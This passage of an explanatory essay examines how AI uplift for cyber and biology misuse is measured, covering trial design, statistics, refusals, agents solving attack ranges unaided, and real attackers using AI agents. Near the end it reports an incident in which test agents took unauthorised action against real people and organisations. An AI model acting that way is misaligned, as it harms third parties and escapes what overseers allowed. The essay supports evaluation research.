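Refusals raise a similar question even when the model doesn't change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the biology trial used some models with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Removing safeguards is a good way to measure what the models could contribute, but the result may overstate how much they help people who have only the public version.

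A model chosen for a long trial can be outdated before the trial ends. Companies launched four new leading models while the biology trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper benchmarks that companies run for each release. According to METR's post, this works only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

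Righetti also argues that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. That is true if everyone in the AI group can use the new model, but to measure that model's own effect, researchers need another group of participants, and recruiting them is one of the main expenses.

### What participants expect

People in an uplift study know whether they are using a chatbot, so researchers can't give the control group a placebo as they could in a drug trial. Discouragement may have affected RAND's control group, but the guidelines also describe the opposite reaction, in which people without AI work harder to prove they don't need it, making the uplift look smaller. People with AI may also try harder at first because the tool is new to them.

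Researchers can at least hide who had AI from the markers. The guidelines recommend removing identifying information and shuffling the answers before marking. This keeps the markers' expectations from affecting the scores, but it doesn't address the participants' effort. Researchers can record effort in activity logs, and promising the control group access to AI after the study might reduce resentment. A comparison of two models has an advantage because participants need not know which one they have.

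Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers must decide whether participants' expectations are a nuisance or part of realistic AI use. The answer seems to differ between the AI group and the control group. Real attackers know when they are using AI, so any confidence it gives them is part of its effect. But attackers without AI haven't just been randomly assigned to go without it, so disappointment in the control group comes purely from the study.

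### Time and realism

The time limit can change the uplift even if the people, the task and the model stay the same. In this invented example, AI mostly helps people finish sooner:

| Time allowed | Finish without AI | Finish with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| 8 hours | 20% | 38% | 18 points |
| 16 hours | 45% | 50% | 5 points |

If researchers allow 16 hours and record when each person finishes, readers can also work out the uplift at 4 or 8 hours, although people might pace themselves differently with a shorter limit. But longer studies cost more and give people more chances to drop out, share advice or use forbidden tools. They also leave more time for the model to change.

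Paskov and colleagues describe the same trade-off for realism. Short, tightly controlled studies make it easier to tell what AI caused, while long studies in everyday settings are closer to real use but harder to control. The interviewee working on the cybersecurity experiment worried that its practice systems might not resemble real ones, in which case "who cares about the uplift".

Another interviewee stressed that a study has to limit the routes participants can take to a goal, and that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. For example, a trial about guessing passwords would not show whether AI helps people write deceptive emails.

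Interviewees suggested that organisations build shared libraries of tasks and ask specialists, before a study starts, how well each task represents the real activity. Organisations would then share the cost, but Paskov and colleagues warn that researchers might settle on tasks that are easy to measure instead of ones that matter. Companies could also release a product in stages and compare early users with late ones. This comparison is realistic and fairly cheap, but it is of little use for offensive tasks because researchers can't normally observe how often attackers succeed.

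### How many people a study needs

Suppose 8 of 40 novices finish a task without AI and 15 of 40 finish with it. The success rates are 20% and about 38%, so the uplift is about 18 points. To find the standard error, a measure of how much this figure would vary by chance, we calculate p(1 − p)/n for each group, where p is the success rate and n the number of people. We then add the two results and take the square root:

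√(0.2 × 0.8/40 + 0.375 × 0.625/40) ≈ 0.099, or 9.9 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about −2 to +37 points. Now suppose the study also includes 80 technical participants, who already have relevant skills:

| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 8 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 17.5 | −2 to +37 |
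| Technical participants | 24 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 5 | −16 to +26 |
| Difference between the tiers | | | 12.5 | −16 to +41 |

Novices might gain anywhere from 16 points less to 41 points more than technical participants, so this study could not establish whether AI narrows the skill gap between the two groups.

A study would need about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the novices' uplift at the usual significance threshold. It would need about 430 in each of four groups, or more than 1,700 people, for the same chance of detecting the difference in uplift between the tiers. The guidelines suggest, as a rule of thumb, that testing whether AI helps one type of person more takes four times as many people as testing its overall effect. This assumes that the difference is as large as the overall effect, and if it is half as large, the study needs 16 times as many.

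Researchers can reduce these numbers by having everyone work both with and without AI, as Basque and colleagues did. But people may carry over what they learned in the first session, and this design also needs two tasks of similar difficulty.

### A stricter threshold

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise less than 5% of the time when AI has no effect (p < 0.05). The guidelines recommend a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because early studies can set precedents for a young field and researchers can analyse the same data in many ways until one gives a striking result. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for very large studies registered in advance.

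In small studies, the stricter threshold misses most real effects. Suppose researchers run 100 trials with 40 people per group. In 20 of them, AI actually raises the success rate from 20% to about 38%, and in the other 80 it has no effect.

| Threshold | Real uplifts detected, out of 20 | False findings of uplift, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | About 8 | About 2 |
| 0.005 | About 3 | Fewer than 1 |

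The stricter threshold prevents about two false alarms but misses about five more real uplifts. That may be a good tradeoff for a claim that AI makes office workers more productive. For the question of whether a model helps people attack computer networks, missing a real effect is probably worse than a false alarm, although a false alarm can also do harm, such as by restricting a model that defenders could use.

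The guidelines recommend reporting exact p-values and intervals, describing evidence as "suggestive" or "strong" rather than treating the threshold as a simple pass or fail, and recruiting enough people for the stricter threshold. In this example, an 80% chance of detecting the uplift would require about 170 people per group, compared with about 100 at the usual threshold. Researchers may be able to recruit that many students, but skilled security testers are scarcer. A small study that applies the stricter threshold anyway will probably find "no significant uplift" whether or not AI helps.

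### Why "no significant uplift" doesn't mean "no uplift"

The biology trial found no significant difference in its main outcome. But when Hong and colleagues pooled the data across tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% credible interval, the range of plausible values, ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The trial therefore doesn't prove that AI didn't help, or that it raised success by 40%.

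The result was still useful. METR's post reports that it surprised most of the biology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), and that several lowered their risk estimates somewhat. That was reasonable, because the trial was evidence against a very large uplift.

To show that uplift is negligible, researchers can adapt Doria and colleagues' non-inferiority test to check whether the data rule out an uplift large enough to matter. The guidelines recommend considering this approach, called equivalence testing, when researchers expect little or no effect.

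Suppose a 10-percentage-point uplift would be worrying, and 8 of 40 people succeed in each group. The estimated uplift is zero, but the interval runs from about −18 to +18 points, so the study can't rule out a worrying effect. If AI truly made no difference, a study would need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point uplift. RAND's trial of offensive tasks had fewer than 80 people per group, even with both skill tiers combined.

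## What is left to measure when an AI agent can do the task alone?

In RAND's trial, almost nobody finished the harder attack chains, even with a chatbot and eight hours. Sperisen and colleagues, who had all worked on that trial, later gave the same challenges to the agent Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, both available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model fees for the whole set were less than $20.

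The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and supervised it lightly to work around processes that had stopped responding. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges, even without security expertise.

In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning to defenders, since a system that its owners have only partly cleaned up after an attack may be easier to attack again. The reuse is also a small flaw in the retest, because the second model would have needed more time and money if it had started from scratch.

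### Would novices have done as well?

The retest had no novice participants, so it shows what an agent can do when supervised by people who had already run a trial with the same challenges. They knew that the challenges could be solved and probably had some idea of how long a step should take, even if they kept that knowledge out of the instructions. A novice whose screen has not changed for ten minutes must decide whether the agent is working, stuck or finished. In the retest, the researchers were the ones who noticed failures, which is the first stage of error recovery.

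How much this help matters depends on how often the agent stalls. Suppose researchers recruit 100 novices and give them an agent that always solves the challenge unless it stalls. Eighty manage to install it, and it stalls for 40 of them.

| Share of people with a stalled agent who notice and restart it | Novices who finish, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| All | 80 |
| Half | 60 |
| None | 40 |

If the researchers installed the agent and restarted every stalled run themselves, they would report a success rate of 100% in all three cases.

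Still, restarting a stalled program takes no knowledge of security, and a chatbot could explain how to do it. Even the bottom row would mean an uplift of nearly 40 percentage points, because hardly anyone finished RAND's harder chains without AI. Sperisen and colleagues are probably right that agents have made these challenges much easier for novices, but their retest can't show how many novices would succeed.

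### One beginner with an agent

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a single beginner for almost a year. The participant, one of the paper's two authors, was a computer science student who had never tried a capture-the-flag challenge or a penetration test. But the student had about six years' experience operating and engineering computer systems, and would not have counted as a novice in many studies.

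The student used the open-source agent CAI, mostly with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models. After practising on five challenges, the student attempted five more from an Austrian national contest and solved four. Schachner and Wachter compared the results with a survey of 29 people who had tried challenges from the same contest.

| Official difficulty | Solved by the student? | Student's hours | Survey average | Student's attempts | Survey average |
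|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Yes | 7 | 1.8 | 19 | 4.4 |
| Easy (first) | Yes | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Easy (second) | Yes | 1 | 2.3 | 5 | 2.7 |
| Medium | No | 10 | 3.3 | 20 | 2.3 |
| Hard | Yes | 4 | 7.7 | 10 | 5.0 |

The student spent longer on the beginner challenge than on the hard one. The agent could not use a debugging tool correctly on the beginner challenge, so the student had to do part of the work by hand. Someone without an engineering background might have given up there. The official ratings describe how hard a challenge is for people and may not predict where a person with an agent will get stuck.

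The student spent less time per attempt than the survey average on every challenge. Schachner and Wachter suggest that agents could help learners explore many strategies quickly. But people who fail quickly also do well on this measure. On the medium challenge, the student averaged 30 minutes per attempt and never solved it, while an expert in the survey took an hour and solved it on the first attempt. Many quick attempts could reflect productive exploration or the aimless changes that Perkins saw in "movers".

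The study can't show how much the agent helped, because the student never attempted comparable challenges without it. The survey is not a proper control group either. Most respondents had used AI in their work, they reported their own times, and only four gave results for each of the two hardest challenges. Schachner and Wachter sensibly ran no significance tests on data from a single student.

The student's account is more informative about what the agent contributed. Before the study, the student had not known "how and where to start", and found that the agent gave an overview and broke problems into small steps. This resembles RAND's onboarding uplift, but the student is one of the paper's two authors, and the other analysed the student's recollections.

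### An attack with nobody helping

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested agents working without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results on its hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The range, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive research. Its designers gave it stronger security than earlier ranges and did not deliberately leave a way in.

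OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

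Twelve successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if the model's true success rate on this network were below about 74%. But repeated runs on one network can't show how often the model would succeed on others.

The models received only a goal. According to Zorz, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. These activities are a large part of debugging, and agents had recently been bad at them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as TechInformed summarised it, described agents that lost track of what they were doing and could not recover from simple errors without human help. On Zero Energy, the newest models no longer needed that help.

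The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was also small, with no real users.

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards as well, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with those models. Safeguards made a noticeable difference in RAND's original trial. Aguirre and colleagues report that models refused requests from half of the participants who had AI, and that 40% of those refused, or about one in five of all participants with AI, needed at least three follow-ups.

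### Are human studies still worth running?

One view is that tests of the model alone now matter more. If an agent can finish an attack unaided, researchers don't need volunteers to show that the danger exists. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median price would cost about $2,000, compared with $1.9 million for the biology trial. OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold already depends on the model's own performance.

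Tests of agents alone also have limits. Sperisen and colleagues warn that capture-the-flag challenges may soon be too easy to show differences between models. They want tests to include active defenders, who can detect and respond to attacks. Such tests are more realistic but cost more, and their results depend on the defenders' skill. Defenders can also use AI, so a test that measures only attackers may exaggerate the overall change in risk.

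Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security company's evaluation, supports the case for including defenders. It gives these average success rates:

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion (avoiding security measures) | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra has reached the maximum score on the first two types of task, so those tasks can't measure further improvement. Its score for evasion, which presumably matters most when somebody is looking for intruders, hardly changed. Irregular also found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Zero Energy was hardened too, but "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and the two organisations tested different systems.

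The other view is that human studies are still necessary because a model's score doesn't show who can use the model or where they get stuck. Aguirre and colleagues recommend making studies of people working with AI a standard part of testing. RAND published that recommendation less than a month before Sperisen and colleagues called for active defenders, and four people helped write both reports. A study could combine the two proposals by giving people agents and having them face a defended network.

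A person steering an agent could also achieve more than the agent does alone, as AISI acknowledges. In Yu and colleagues' penetration test, some people rescued a stalled agent, though one gave up when the agent stopped.

An agent that completes an attack unaided has that capability, even if novices using the agent in a trial fail. But the agent's success doesn't show how many people could use the capability, which depends on what they still have to do themselves.

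### What people still have to do

Setting up the agent is the most obvious remaining step. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical people may find installing and running Claude Code daunting, but expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help. That seems plausible, but they did not measure it. Schachner and Wachter's student had worked with computer systems for years, so that case provides little evidence about people who have never used a command line.

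Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* adds evidence about choosing goals. It describes an analysis of more than 1,000 agent sessions that the research group OALABS recovered from an attacker's files. The attacker often gave only vague instructions and let the agent work out the details. The sessions record breaches of at least 14 companies but contain no confirmation that the attacker made any money. The agent could make up for missing technical skill once it had a target, but profiting from a breach may require other abilities.

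These sessions don't prove that the attacker was a novice, because an expert might also write vague instructions to save time. Other evidence does suggest inexperience. For example, the attacker asked the agent to edit a CV that contained the attacker's full name.

Capture-the-flag challenges reveal little about choosing goals because the organisers provide the goal. AISI likewise told the models on Zero Energy what to achieve. The challenges may also encourage people to hand control to the AI. Tang and colleagues found that many teams intended to work alongside the AI but gave it entire tasks once under pressure.

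Error recovery can matter less when an attacker is free to choose another target. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an individual or small group that used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in early 2026. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, rates the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium. When the attacker met stronger defences, they usually moved on to an easier target.

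This attacker might have scored zero on a challenge with a single target, but with thousands of possible targets, they could succeed often without learning to recover from a failure. Suppose an attacker can break into 2% of systems and gives up immediately on the rest. A trial with one system per person would probably record a failure, but an attacker who tried 30,000 systems would get into about 600. AI can therefore cause a lot of harm by increasing the number of attempts, even if it barely raises the chance that any one attempt succeeds.

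The AWS case also shows why judging an agent's output still matters. The AI's plans contained technically accurate commands, but the attacker struggled to adapt them when a system differed from what the plan assumed. Schachner and Wachter's student had to reject or refine suggestions that were too general or did not fit the task, and admitted relying on the agent more after repeated obstacles, which is when its suggestions most need checking. The experts who marked Yu and colleagues' penetration test also rejected a larger share of findings from people with the agent. None of these sources compares how well novices and experts spot bad output from the same agent, so the size of any difference is unknown.

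Newer AI agents may make some failures easier to notice and others harder. The attacker in the AWS case could not debug failed attempts, even with AI. Newer agents can do much more of the debugging themselves, as they did on Zero Energy, so a similar attacker might now get further. But an agent can also keep working without apparent problems while doing something its user never intended.

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at AISI took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of the 122 runs of one security challenge, which researchers ran with several models. The institute's security specialists, who had monitoring tools, noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what had happened. A novice working alone might not have caught the problem.

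An attacker might not mind if an agent harms other people, but the agent's unplanned activity could still expose the attacker. Both real attackers left their files where other people could obtain them, which is how investigators learned so much about the two. More careful attackers are less likely to leave such records, so cases like these probably make attackers who use AI look more careless than they are on average.
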